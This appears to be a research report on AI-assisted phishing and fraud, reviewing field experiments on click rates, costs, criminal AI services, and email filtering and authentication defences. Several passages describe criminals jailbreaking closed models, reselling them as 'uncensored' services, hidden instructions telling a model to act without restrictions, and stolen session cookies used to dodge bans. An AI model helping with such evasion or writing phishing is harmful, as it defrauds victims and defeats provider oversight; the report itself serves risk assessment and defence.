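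Phishing relies on persuasive everyday writing, which a model can learn from genuine business letters, customer-service emails, reminders and sales messages. These are spread throughout its training data, and they also teach it the office work that people want from it. A developer who removed enough of them to prevent phishing would have a model that could not write a convincing email.

The developer could instead remove only material about fraud, such as collections of scam emails and guides to committing it. The model would lose little general ability and might be less useful to a beginner who did not know which frauds to attempt. But fraud is a narrow topic closely related to ordinary commerce, so it is more like the niche subjects for which filtering has failed than a whole field such as medicine.

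Material filtered out of the training data would also be easy to replace. A few sentences describing the false situation give a model most of what it needs to write the message, just as the filtered biology models could answer questions when given an abstract. Anyone who wanted to retrain the model could find examples in an ordinary spam folder, whereas a shortage of expert data may make biological knowledge harder to restore.

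The case for filtering is stronger for the technical parts of some attacks, such as writing malicious software. But Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from the closely related skills that defenders need. A fake sign-in page is a simpler example of this problem, because its visible parts use the same code as a real one.

Filtering fraud out of training data could also harm defenders. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removing dangerous material could leave models "naive" and unable to detect when someone was using them maliciously. Rathi and Radford's results partly support this. Their filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text, but had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another. A model that had seen little fraud might similarly recognise that an email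 was about a payment but struggle to tell a scam from a real invoice, as a mail filter must.

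## How well does phishing written by AI work on real people?

A fraudster who removes a local model's refusals keeps its ability to write persuasive messages. Experiments with leading closed models may not show how well those messages work, because a model that runs on a single graphics card is usually smaller and less capable. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) used small open-weight models to send phishing messages to the staff of a German university, with the university's agreement. About one in ten recipients clicked on the messages that the AI had tailored to them. The click rate was lower for generic messages and more than twice as high for messages that an expert had tailored by hand.

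### A field experiment with small local models

Earlier field studies of AI-written phishing, including one with 36,699 recipients, sent the same text to many people. Czybik and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could tailor every message automatically, starting with only a list of email addresses. They worked with TU Braunschweig, which has 7,741 employees, and found public information online about 4,010 of them.

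Three open-weight models produced the emails. Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) picked out the passages about each person from web pages. DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion) condensed them into a profile. Phi-4 (14 billion) chose a suitable sender from a prepared list and wrote the email, typically a conference invitation, an offer of collaboration or an administrative notice. Because small models often produced badly structured emails, the researchers first trained Phi-4 on fictitious examples written by GPT-4o, a closed model.

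The researchers sent these tailored emails to 3,310 people. A senior security researcher wrote emails by hand to another 100, chosen at random from those with public information, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else received one of two generic messages, either a staff survey invitation written by GPT-4o or a password notice that the researchers adapted from the university's earlier training exercises.

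All staff had been warned a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming. The university also set its spam filter to let the messages through, although it flagged only one of 3,949 emails when exposed to the attacks.

Czybik and colleagues report click rates of 24.2 per cent for hand-written spear phishing, 10.0 per cent for AI spear phishing, 4.1 per cent for the generic human message and 3.7 per cent for the generic AI one. They conclude that personalisation by AI almost triples the click rate.

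### Comparing people with similar public profiles

The 10.0 per cent rate for the AI spear phishing emails is based on emails sent, while the other three rates are based on emails delivered. The comparable figure is 10.4 per cent, or 330 clicks from 3,177 delivered emails.

A larger problem makes the AI's advantage look too big. Everyone who received AI spear phishing had some public information online, but 85 per cent of the delivered generic messages went to people about whom the researchers had found nothing. Those people were less likely to click on the generic AI message, and they may differ in other ways, such as having inactive accounts. The researchers anticipated this and also sent generic messages to 600 randomly chosen people with public information, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives clicks as a share of delivered emails.

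| Recipients | AI spear phishing | Generic AI message | Generic human message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short public profile | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 7 of 92 (7.6%) | 3 of 91 (3.3%) |
| Medium public profile | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 6 of 83 (7.2%) | 6 of 98 (6.1%) |
| Long public profile | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 5 of 89 (5.6%) | 5 of 94 (5.3%) |
| Everyone with a public profile | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 14 of 283 (4.9%) |
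| No public profile | Not sent | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) |

Among people with public profiles, the click rate for AI spear phishing was about 1.5 times that of the generic AI message and 2.1 times that of the generic human one. It was about 1.8 times the 5.9 per cent rate for the two generic messages combined, so personalisation came closer to doubling the click rate than tripling it.

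Some of these comparisons rest on very few clicks. If AI spear phishing and the generic AI message worked equally well, a gap as large as the one between 10.4 and 6.8 per cent would still appear by chance about one time in fifteen. The evidence for a difference between AI spear phishing and the two generic messages combined is much stronger, because a gap that large would appear by chance roughly one time in a thousand if they worked equally well.

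Each generic rate also comes from a single message. Two of the university's own exercises in 2024 used generic password notices and had rates of 5.3 and 7.0 per cent, so a different generic message might have narrowed the gap further.

People with the longest profiles were about half as likely as others to click on AI spear phishing, and for them it drew barely more clicks than a generic message. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles more heavily and lost details that would have made the emails convincing. But the median email reused 17 per cent of the words in a long profile, only slightly less than the 18 per cent for a shorter one. Another possibility is that people with a large public presence receive more unsolicited invitations and are warier of them.

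The expert's hand-written messages drew 24 clicks from 99 deliveries (24.2 per cent). With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 34 per cent, but even 17 per cent is well above the AI's 10.4 per cent. One specialist wrote all the messages, so an ordinary fraudster might do worse. More advanced models might exceed 24.2 per cent, which Czybik and colleagues treat as their upper bound, because it reflects only seven minutes of one person's work. In a small trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models had, which suggests that stronger models would narrow the gap.

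The warning to staff probably lowered all the click rates. Czybik and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound because, in an earlier experiment they cite, people who had received no warning clicked more. The warning's effect on the comparison between messages is less clear. Staff who had just seen training material may have been more wary of a password notice than of an invitation that mentioned their own research.

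### Smaller experiments with closed models

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher click rate. The study recruited 101 people, mainly through university campuses and mailing lists, and randomly divided them into four groups of about 25. For two of the groups, GPT-4o searched for information about the participants and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails sent to them. Both are closed models.

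Of the people who received a fully automated message, 54 per cent clicked. The rate was 56 per cent for AI messages that a person checked and could correct, 54 per cent for emails written by human experts, and 12 per cent for an adapted spam message. The researchers concluded that AI performed on par with human experts. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, appeared in February 2026, but it reports results for the same 101 people and the same 2024 models, so it is not a second measurement.

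The groups were too small to establish that the AI equalled the experts. A result of 14 clicks from 26 people is consistent with an underlying click rate anywhere from about 35 to 71 per cent. The comparison also favoured the AI, which tailored each email to its recipient, while the experts sent their whole group the same email about a cross-disciplinary research project. The TU Braunschweig experiment is a better test of human spear phishing because a person tailored every message, and in that experiment the human clearly outperformed the AI.

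A formatting error complicates the comparison further. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link appeared in an expanded form that Heiding and colleagues had not intended, and 72 per cent of those recipients clicked. That leaves a click rate of about 38 per cent among the 13 people whose email displayed correctly.

The difference between 54 per cent in this experiment and 10 per cent in Braunschweig is weak evidence that closed models write better phishing than local ones, because the recipients differed. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had signed up, for a $5 gift card or donation, to receive what the researchers described as targeted marketing emails. They had also stated their affiliation and field, which helped the AI find the right person and compile an accurate, useful profile in 88 per cent of cases. The university staff in Braunschweig had supplied no information about themselves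 and were expecting phishing.

The 11 per cent reported earlier for Heiding and Lermen's study of older people is the share of the 108 volunteers who clicked at least once, and each volunteer received between one and three emails. The success rate per email, the measure used in the other two experiments, was 4.5 per cent (12 of 268).

Meta's models wrote the most successful messages, with 8 clicks from 91 emails. Grok had 3 from 83 and Claude 1 from 22, while 40 emails by DeepSeek and 33 by GPT drew no clicks. The models cannot be ranked from these figures, because the emails also used different templates and the order depends on only a few clicks. No volunteer received a scam written by a person, so the experiment cannot show whether AI made the messages more effective. The volunteers came from a seniors' community and a computer club in California and knew they were taking part in a study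 about email, which may have made them more careful than usual.

### When personal details help

Adding facts about the recipient does not always make a message more convincing. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States for details about their jobs and had GPT-4o write eight phishing emails for each person. The least personal emails mentioned only the workplace. The second level added the person's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the most personal emails could also use a colleague's name and a shared project.

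Participants knew that every message was fake and chose what they would do if they received it. The share who said they would open the link was 31.9 per cent at the lowest level, about 36 per cent at the two middle levels and 43.0 per cent at the highest. Only the highest level differed clearly from the lowest. These percentages are useful for comparing the levels but should not be read as click rates, because people who know they are judging phishing are in a very different situation from people reading their email.

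The participants' written comments help explain the modest gain. In about two-thirds of the comments on personal details, participants said the details made a message more convincing, and in the other third they said the details made it less convincing. One participant was suspicious of a request to bring lesson plans because their job did not involve any. Others said a colleague making that request would have phoned or used the office chat system. The basic facts were right because the participants had supplied the details themselves. An attacker who relies on web searches will get more of them wrong.

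Personal detail also changed what people said they would do when they did not intend to click. Among those responses, the share that chose to report the message fell from 37 per cent at the lowest level of detail to 28 per cent at the highest, while the share that chose to delete it rose from 14 to 20 per cent. If employees behave the same way at work, employers could find spear phishing harder to notice even when it fails, because deleting a message alerts nobody else.

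In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) took personal details from a different source, the public Instagram posts of 200 people. They generated 17,916 emails with three closed models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and two open-weight ones (Gemma 7B and Llama 3.3). For ethical reasons, they sent none of the emails to those 200 people and instead paid 70 participants to rate a small selection. On a scale from 1 to 5, the AI-written emails scored 2.75 for suspiciousness, compared with 4.44 for real phishing emails from an industry database.

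That gap probably exaggerates the AI's advantage. The database consists of emails that someone had already reported as phishing, so it contains few of the messages that fooled everyone. The raters were also strangers to the targets and could not tell whether a detail was true. The typical email contained between 17 and 50 names, places, organisations and similar items, but only one or two came from the target's posts, and the model had invented most of the rest. The real recipient might notice an invented detail that a stranger would miss, such as a friend they had never met.

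Another reason for caution is that participants rated the AI-written phishing less suspicious, on average, than genuine business emails from the archive of the energy company Enron, which scored 3.11. Old office emails may seem odd out of context, so suspicion ratings are a poor substitute for observing what people do.

The open-weight models did lag behind the closed ones in making the sender seem credible, which matters to an attacker. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues used other AI models to judge all the emails, after checking those judgements against human ones. By this measure, 57 per cent of Llama's emails and 59 per cent of Gemma's had a credible sender, compared with 78 to 88 per cent for the closed models. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the gap may now be a different size.

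### Phone calls and long conversations

Voice phishing used to require a person to make every call. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) replaced the caller with GPT-4-Turbo, a closed model, connected to commercial speech-to-text and text-to-speech services. The system used ready-made synthetic voices and did not imitate anyone the listener knew.

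For ethical reasons, the 240 participants played employees at an invented company, and each held some sensitive and some non-sensitive information. The system then telephoned them and tried to obtain the sensitive information. It succeeded with 52 per cent of participants overall. Of those who had received no warning about the risk, 77 per cent disclosed the information, compared with 33 per cent of those who had received the most explicit warning. About two-thirds of all participants found the conversation realistic.

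This experiment measured whether people disclosed secrets, which is closer to real harm than a click. But the secrets were fictional, and participants lost nothing by revealing them. Figueiredo and colleagues caution against applying the percentages to real life. They also had no human caller for comparison, so the result shows that an automated call can work, but not how it compares with a call from a human fraudster.

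*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) directly compared AI with people in romance-baiting, a slower form of fraud. In this fraud, a scammer builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks or months and then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. In the study, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners for a week. They believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent set up to text like a person.

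Participants reported more trust in the AI than in the human. When the partners later made a request, 46 per cent complied with the AI's and 18 per cent with the human's, or roughly ten people against four. These numbers are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, and much of the gap could be due to how skilled the human operators were. The result is still notable because the AI was better than people at building trust, while in the email experiments AI at best matched human experts.

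The week of conversation covers the part of the fraud that takes the most labour. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them trafficking victims forced to take part. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on finding targets and winning their trust. Senior staff took over to extract the money, and the experiment did not test whether an AI could do that too.

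### The cost of a click, and what it is worth

The emails written by local models in Braunschweig cost about $0.03 each. Czybik and colleagues spent $20 on web searches and estimate the cost of about 50 hours on a rented graphics card at $100, for a total of $120 across 4,010 emails. One recipient in ten clicked, so each click cost about $0.30.

The expert needed seven minutes for each email and 24.2 per cent of recipients clicked, so each click took about 29 minutes of skilled labour. Heiding and colleagues' economic analysis uses an average hourly wage of $34.55 for the United States and $2.25 for the world. At the American wage, 29 minutes costs about $16.70, or 56 times as much as a click obtained with AI. At the global wage it costs about $1.09, less than four times as much. AI therefore saves much less money for a criminal group that already has cheap or forced labour.

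A fraudster can also send everyone the same generic message, which costs almost nothing to write. AI-personalised emails got about 4.5 more clicks per 100 people with public profiles than generic ones did. Those 100 personalised emails cost $3 to produce, so each extra click cost about $0.66.

The cost per click depends more on who receives the emails than on the price of running the model. Heiding and colleagues paid about $0.04 an email for closed models, slightly more than the emails cost in Braunschweig, but so many of their volunteers clicked that each click cost only about $0.07.

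None of these figures includes the work of building the system. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building theirs took about 260 hours, worth some $16,000. That would add $49 to the cost of each click if spread over the 330 clicks in Braunschweig, or $1.60 if spread over 10,000. Automation pays off for someone who attacks many thousands of people or uses software that others have already written.

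In most frauds, the attacker gains nothing from a click alone. The links in all three email experiments led to a harmless page of information or survey questions, and the researchers did not try to obtain a password or a payment. Some people who clicked would have stopped at a fake sign-in page. In Braunschweig, the few people who answered a follow-up survey after clicking on AI spear phishing tended to agree that they had suspected something was wrong.

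Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click on a phishing link earns the attacker money, so they used figures from legitimate online marketing. There, between 0.6 and 7.9 per cent of visits lead to a sale, depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35 per cent. They also assumed that each successful fraud brings in $136, an industry estimate. Their conclusion that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable depends on these figures.

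As a rough estimate under the same assumptions, an attacker paying $0.30 a click recovers the cost of the AI-written emails if one click in about 450 leads to a successful fraud, well below even the lowest marketing rate. An expert paid the global average wage would need one success in about 125 clicks, and one paid the American wage would need one in eight, a higher rate than the best-performing industry achieves. All three real thresholds are higher, because these figures leave out the cost of registering domains, delivering the emails and turning stolen passwords into money.

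Click rates don't measure the success of frauds that have no link, such as the false change of bank details sent to the furniture maker. None of these experiments tested whether an accounts clerk would make the payment. Business email compromise cost victims about $123,000 per complaint in the FBI's 2025 figures, so it can be worth a criminal's time to spend days writing to one firm by hand.

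## How much do criminals gain from open-weight models?

Criminals use open-weight models, but nobody has reliably measured how much extra fraud they commit as a result. Experiments on phishing emails show what an attacker could achieve. Evidence about real criminals comes from files that investigators recover, accounts that AI companies ban, complaints from victims, and advertisements on criminal forums, but very little of it connects a particular theft to a particular model.

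### Recovered files and banned accounts

The strongest evidence comes from the computers criminals use. Programs that connect to a hosted AI model often save the user's requests on the machine, where investigators may later find them. In *Keep going bro, you've got this*, security researchers at Cisco Talos studied such records and found that novices could create malicious tools, though with limited success, while advanced users produced sophisticated ones. These logs identify the model and show what the user wanted, but they don't necessarily show whether anyone lost money.

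Companies that run closed models have similar evidence about their own users, including the malicious networks that OpenAI has reported disrupting. This evidence also shows which model was used but rarely how much was lost. The companies choose which cases to publish, and "malicious networks" is a wider category than fraud.

Police agencies learn more about the fraud than about the models used to commit it. According to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime* (2026), fraudsters use generative AI to personalise their stories and write scripts for call-centre staff. They also use voice chatbots to telephone large numbers of people and pass promising targets to a human. Citing industry intelligence, Europol adds that criminals frequently rely on jailbroken public models. This is an overall judgement rather than a count of cases.

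### Complaint figures

The FBI's report on 2025 was its first annual cybercrime report to include AI-assisted offending, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI labelled 22,364 complaints as AI-related (2.2 per cent of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3 per cent of all losses). The average loss in these complaints was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. But investment scams, which tend to cause large losses with or without AI, accounted for 71 per cent of the AI-related losses.

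The label misses any AI that victims did not notice, and it might include investment schemes that only advertised AI trading. It also does not separate open-weight models from closed ones.

The Consumer Federation of America, a US non-profit, estimates the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, as summarised in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the federation appears to have multiplied all the FBI's figures by the same amount. If so, its AI figure is not independent evidence of how often fraudsters use AI.

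Losses reported to the FBI grew from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. Losses doubled again by 2025, so they grew at least as fast before language models became widely available as they did afterwards. AI may have contributed to the later growth, but the rising total doesn't show how much.

### Criminal AI services

Advertisements for criminal AI services are plentiful, but they are much weaker evidence of what criminals gain. *Malla* (2024), an academic study of nine underground marketplaces, found that criminal services that use language models, also called mallas, increased rapidly between April and October 2023. Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* (2026) puts the usual subscription at $30 to $200 a month.

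MessiahGPT is an AI service that offers 50 free queries and paid plans from $8 a month, according to *Weaponized AI* (2026) by the security company Trellix. Its seller promises phishing kits and social engineering scripts, and claims to have trained a new model from scratch with no safety training. Trellix confirmed that the service was live but could not verify any of the technical claims. Ticong (2026) reported on Trellix's research in August 2026 in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*.

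Luciferus appeared on a hacking forum the same month. Its seller claims to run a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos could not verify that claim either. Sophos judged "with low confidence" that the service uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It added that training a model from scratch takes considerable expertise, data and computing, so many such services are probably adapted open-weight models.

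Sophos tested Luciferus once, using the cheapest plan to request a simple piece of malicious software. The service returned source code, which the researchers did not run. The result supports the seller's claim that Luciferus answers openly criminal requests, but it provides no evidence about the quality of the service's phishing messages or how many customers it has.

Researchers learned far more about another service because its source code leaked. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) describes the analysis by the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University. The service used an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the model drew its answers from public cybersecurity articles. Hidden instructions told the model to act as an AI without restrictions. Two of the advertised hacking features did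 not exist. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid.

Other services resell closed models. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, reports that researchers traced Kriminal, a chatbot marketed to criminals as unfiltered, to jailbroken access to xAI's Grok. WormGPT, the best-known name in this market, has been used for tools built on both open-weight and closed models. The original 2023 version reportedly used the open-weight model GPT-J 6B, according to Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team. Cybersecurity Help's *Cybercriminals weaponize jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes later tools, sold as WormGPT or under similar names, that ran on Grok and on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral.

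An advertisement therefore shows little more than that someone hopes to sell a service. Sellers have an incentive to exaggerate, and cheated buyers cannot easily go to the police. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, calls many of these services short-lived, deceptive or opportunistic rebrands, but says the demand is real. The leaked service fits both descriptions, since thousands of people were curious enough to register for a product that did little more than summarise public articles.

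### Why local use is hard to count

No company holds records of what people ask local models, so the public evidence leans heavily towards closed ones.

Suppose 1,000 fraudsters use closed models and another 1,000 use local models. If investigators discover one in ten of the closed-model users but only one in a thousand of the local users, they will report 100 closed-model cases and one local case. These rates are invented, but they show how two equally common practices could lead to very different numbers of reported cases.

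Local use can still leave traces. The software may keep logs on the criminal's own machine, and someone who rents a server to run the model leaves payment records with the server's owner. Investigators normally need a suspect before they can look at these records. The phishing email rarely helps them find one, because its text could have come from an open-weight model, a closed one or a person.

Forum posts only partly show what criminals want. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) found forum users at every skill level exploring open-weight models that they could run themselves to avoid moderation, account bans and exposure. Group-IB likewise reports a shift towards self-hosted systems, but most of the 251 posts it found on exploiting language models targeted ChatGPT and other OpenAI models. The security company ReliaQuest reviewed forum discussions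 and found criminals both manipulating mainstream models and moving to uncensored open-weight ones.

People who discuss a tool may never get it working, and people who use one successfully have little reason to post about it. The small number of confirmed local cases is therefore poor evidence of how common local use is.

### The marginal-risk framework

The marginal risk of open-weight models is the risk they add beyond what existing tools already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for assessing it.

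They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat. For spear phishing, they chose a 2023 study by Hazell. The table gives their assessment of that study and evidence that has appeared since.

| Step | Assessment of Hazell's study | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the attacker and the method | Clear: low-skilled criminals have a model write personalised emails | In Braunschweig, small local models researched and wrote the emails automatically |
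| Establish the existing risk | Partial: examples of successful scams, but no estimate of the total harm | Business email compromise cost $3.05 billion in 2025, about 99% of it in complaints that did not mention AI |
| Examine existing defences | Missing: little analysis of how well they work | The Braunschweig spam filter flagged 1 of 3,949 test emails |
| Show the added risk | Missing: no analysis of whether open-weight models help attackers evade defences | Local models beat generic messages but drew less than half the click rate of an expert's emails |
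| Ask how easily defenders can adapt | Partial: some discussion of defences that use AI | Payment and sign-in checks can work whoever wrote the message |
| State assumptions and uncertainties | Missing: for example, that writing was already cheap without AI | The value of a click and the cost of criminal labour remain uncertain |

Kapoor and colleagues found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven studies, including Hazell's. They concluded that existing research could not properly characterise the marginal risk, which left open whether it was large or small. However, they used spear phishing as an example of a concern that existing measures handle well, because email filters can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it.

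The framework can also give a firm answer. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open-weight image models made it much easier for non-experts to target a specific person, and there was clear evidence of harm. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because attackers already had tools for the job and defenders could use AI too.

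Later experiments provide some of the missing evidence on spear phishing. The spam filter in Braunschweig performed poorly, which weakens the assumption that existing defences would be adequate, although this was one filter at one university. The click rates show that a local model helps someone who would otherwise send everybody the same message. They give no evidence that it does more than save time for someone who can already write good spear phishing messages.

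Kapoor and colleagues also insist on stating the baseline for comparison. Criminals gain something real, if modest per email, compared with having no language models at all, but it is unknown how much they gain compared with having only closed models. The experiments compared emails, and none tracked whether fraudsters with a local model stole more than those who had to rely on a closed one.

### The alternatives open to a criminal

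A fraudster without an open-weight model can still write messages by hand. This suits business email compromise, where a few careful messages may be enough, and groups with cheap or forced labour. But tailoring emails to thousands of recipients would take months of work, even at seven minutes each.

Jailbreaking a closed model costs little and gives a fraudster access to more capable systems than open-weight models. However, the fraudster has to find a new jailbreak whenever the developer patches the old one, and open a new account after every ban.

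Stolen accounts make the fraudster harder to identify. Trellix found a buyer offering between $0.50 and $35 for stolen Claude session cookies, small files that keep a customer signed in. The price depended on the subscription and how much of its allowance remained. When a criminal uses one of these cookies, the requests appear to come from the real customer, but Anthropic can still read them and suspend the account.

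Paid criminal services require the least skill, but the buyer has to trust another criminal. The seller may be able to read every request, may disappear with the payment, or may suffer a leak. If the service resells access to a closed model, the model's developer may also cut it off. Even if the service runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the buyer still has to send requests to the seller.

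| Method | Main cost to the fraudster | Who may see the requests | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | Labour | Nobody | Nobody |
| Jailbreaking a closed model | Repeated attempts and new accounts | The model's developer | The model's developer |
| Using a stolen account | Buying replacements | The model's developer | The developer or the account's owner |
| Paying a criminal service | Subscription and risk of being cheated | The seller, and the developer if the model is closed | The seller, and the developer if the model is closed |
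| Running a local model | Hardware and setup | Nobody else | Nobody |

### Do the alternatives make open weights unimportant?

One position is that open weights add little because a determined fraudster has many other options. The evidence on closed models supports this. Unmodified closed models have written scam messages for researchers, Europol describes frequent jailbreaking, and some supposedly uncensored services actually resell Grok. Without open-weight models, many fraudsters would probably switch to other tools.

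The opposing argument is that only a local model combines automation with freedom from outside control, so these options are not equivalent. Trellix makes this point about APEX AI, an attack-planning tool that its seller advertised as self-hosted. Such a tool sends no usage data to a model provider, and no provider can ban the user. It would also keep working if the seller disappeared. The forum users in Check Point's research give the same reasons for wanting to run their own models.

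How much criminals gain by escaping closed-model companies' monitoring depends on how well those companies detect fraud. A local model removes a serious obstacle if the companies catch most fraudulent accounts within days, but only a small risk that many criminals would accept anyway if they catch few. The companies' published reports do not show which is closer to the truth.

Larger operations probably also gain more from open-weight models. Someone who sends five emails to one furniture maker can write them by hand, or get a closed model to write them by presenting them as office work. A group running hundreds of conversations at once through a closed model is easier for the provider to spot, and a ban would interrupt all of them. The privacy and uninterrupted access of an open-weight model are likely to matter more to that group than any difference in writing quality.

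A lack of skill limits how much criminals gain from AI in more technical crimes. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* examined AI tools advertised on criminal forums as able to automate a whole network attack, and found that the attack is likely to fail if the user cannot interpret the output. Writing phishing messages takes much less skill.

The marginal risk of the next open-weight release also differs from that of open-weight models as a group. A stronger model might help fraudsters research targets or hold long conversations more effectively, but withholding it would not remove the small models they can already use.

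## Can filters catch messages written by AI?

A mail filter can catch a message written by AI because most of its checks do not depend on the text, which is the only part a language model improves. It can examine which server sent the message, where the links lead, what the attachments contain and whether the sender has written to the recipient before. In independent tests, good commercial filters stop almost all mass phishing. There is much less evidence on tailored messages like the one the furniture maker received, which had no link and came from a plausible sender. Mail filters also do nothing about phone calls, text messages, cloned voices or faked video, though phone companies can block some calls and texts.

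### How a mail server checks the sender

An email carries two sender addresses. The recipient sees the one in the From line, while mail servers return undeliverable messages to the other, the envelope address. Basic email software verifies neither, so a fraudster can type a supplier's address into the From line. Three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let the receiving server check whether the sender's domain (the part after the @ sign) is genuine.

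With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. When a message arrives, the receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the envelope address and checks whether the sending server is on it.

In DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server uses a secret key to add a digital signature to the message, and the domain's owner publishes the matching public key. The receiving server uses the public key to confirm that the domain signed the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts.

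Neither SPF nor DKIM checks the domain in the From line, so a fraudster could pass both with their own domain while showing the recipient the supplier's address. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) adds this check. According to Suped's *RFC 9989 explained*, a guide from an email security company, a message passes DMARC if it passes SPF or DKIM and the domain that passed matches the one in the From line. The domain's owner can require an exact match or accept a related subdomain.

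If a message fails, the receiving server looks up whether the domain's owner wants it to do nothing, quarantine the message or reject it. The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), treats this as the owner's preference and leaves the final decision to the receiving organisation. Owners can also ask for reports on mail that uses their domain.

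DMARC can therefore stop a fraudster who puts the supplier's exact domain in the From line, if the supplier asks for failing messages to be rejected and the clerk's mail provider complies. It does not stop a lookalike domain. The fraudster owns that domain and can publish valid records for it, so the checks correctly confirm that the message came from there. Messages from a hijacked mailbox also pass, because the supplier's real servers send and sign them. The IETF standard also discusses attacks on the display name, the name beside the address, which a sender can set to anything.

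### Links, attachments, history and wording

Reputation systems compare the sending domain and each link with records of past abuse. They can also rate a domain registered last week as riskier than one that has sent ordinary mail for ten years. Products vary widely in how many bad links they block. In AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Comparative Test* (2025), which covered security programs and browsers, Avast Free Antivirus blocked 95 per cent of 250 working phishing addresses and Dr. Web Security Space blocked 38 per cent. Neither blocked any of 250 legitimate addresses.

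Attackers can avoid a bad sender reputation by sending mail through a reputable service. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, describe a phishing email sent through Jira, a widely used system for handling support requests. The attacker placed a false warning about a suspended Danish web domain in a support ticket, and Jira emailed it as a routine notification. The message had a valid signature from Jira's owner, Atlassian, and only the link's destination was suspicious.

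Attachment scanners look for known malicious files, and some open an unfamiliar file on an isolated machine to see what it does. Another email in the review came from a Microsoft 365 account that had probably been hijacked, and asked the recipient to process a purchase order. It passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and Microsoft's own filter rated it unlikely to be spam. The attached Word document contained no malicious code, only a link to a phishing page. A scanner has to follow links inside attachments to catch a message like this.

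A filter can also use the history between two correspondents, such as which addresses a clerk normally hears from, which servers those messages come through and what the senders usually ask for. A first message from a domain one letter different from a regular supplier's is then suspicious, however well written it is. This check is weaker against a hijacked mailbox, because the address and the thread are both genuine, but a new account number would still be unusual.

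The last layer of filtering checks a message's wording. Older filters looked for misspellings, stock phrases and threats, which attackers can easily avoid by using a language model. But attackers can't hide what the message asks for without making the fraud less likely to work.

| Layer | What it inspects | Does better writing defeat it? | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Whether the domain in the From line authorised the message | No | Lookalike domains and hijacked accounts |
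| Reputation | The age and past behaviour of domains and links | No | New domains and pages on trusted platforms |
| Attachment scanning | Harmful code and links inside files | No | Harmless-looking files that lead to another page |
| Correspondence history | Whether the sender and request fit earlier messages | Mostly not | Hijacked accounts that continue a real conversation |
| Wording | Errors, stock phrases, pressure and the action requested | Largely, except for the request itself | Calm, fluent messages |

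The fraudulent email sent to the furniture maker had no link or attachment, so fewer layers of filtering could catch it. If it came from the supplier's hijacked mailbox, a filter could detect it only from the request to change bank details and the ways it differed from past messages.

### Independent tests of commercial filters

Răileanu and Luca work for Virus Bulletin, which regularly tests email security products. In May 2026, they sent 99,011 emails through eleven products over 16 days. Of these, 97,781 were spam, including 11,004 with links to phishing or malware sites. Another 1,177 were ordinary legitimate messages, and 53 were newsletters.

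Nine of the eleven products caught at least 99.5 per cent of the phishing and wrongly blocked none of the 1,177 legitimate messages. The best, NoSpamProxy, caught 99.99 per cent. Rspamd, a free open-source filter, caught 54.8 per cent and blocked 39 legitimate messages (3.3 per cent). Its premium version caught 94.1 per cent and blocked two legitimate messages.

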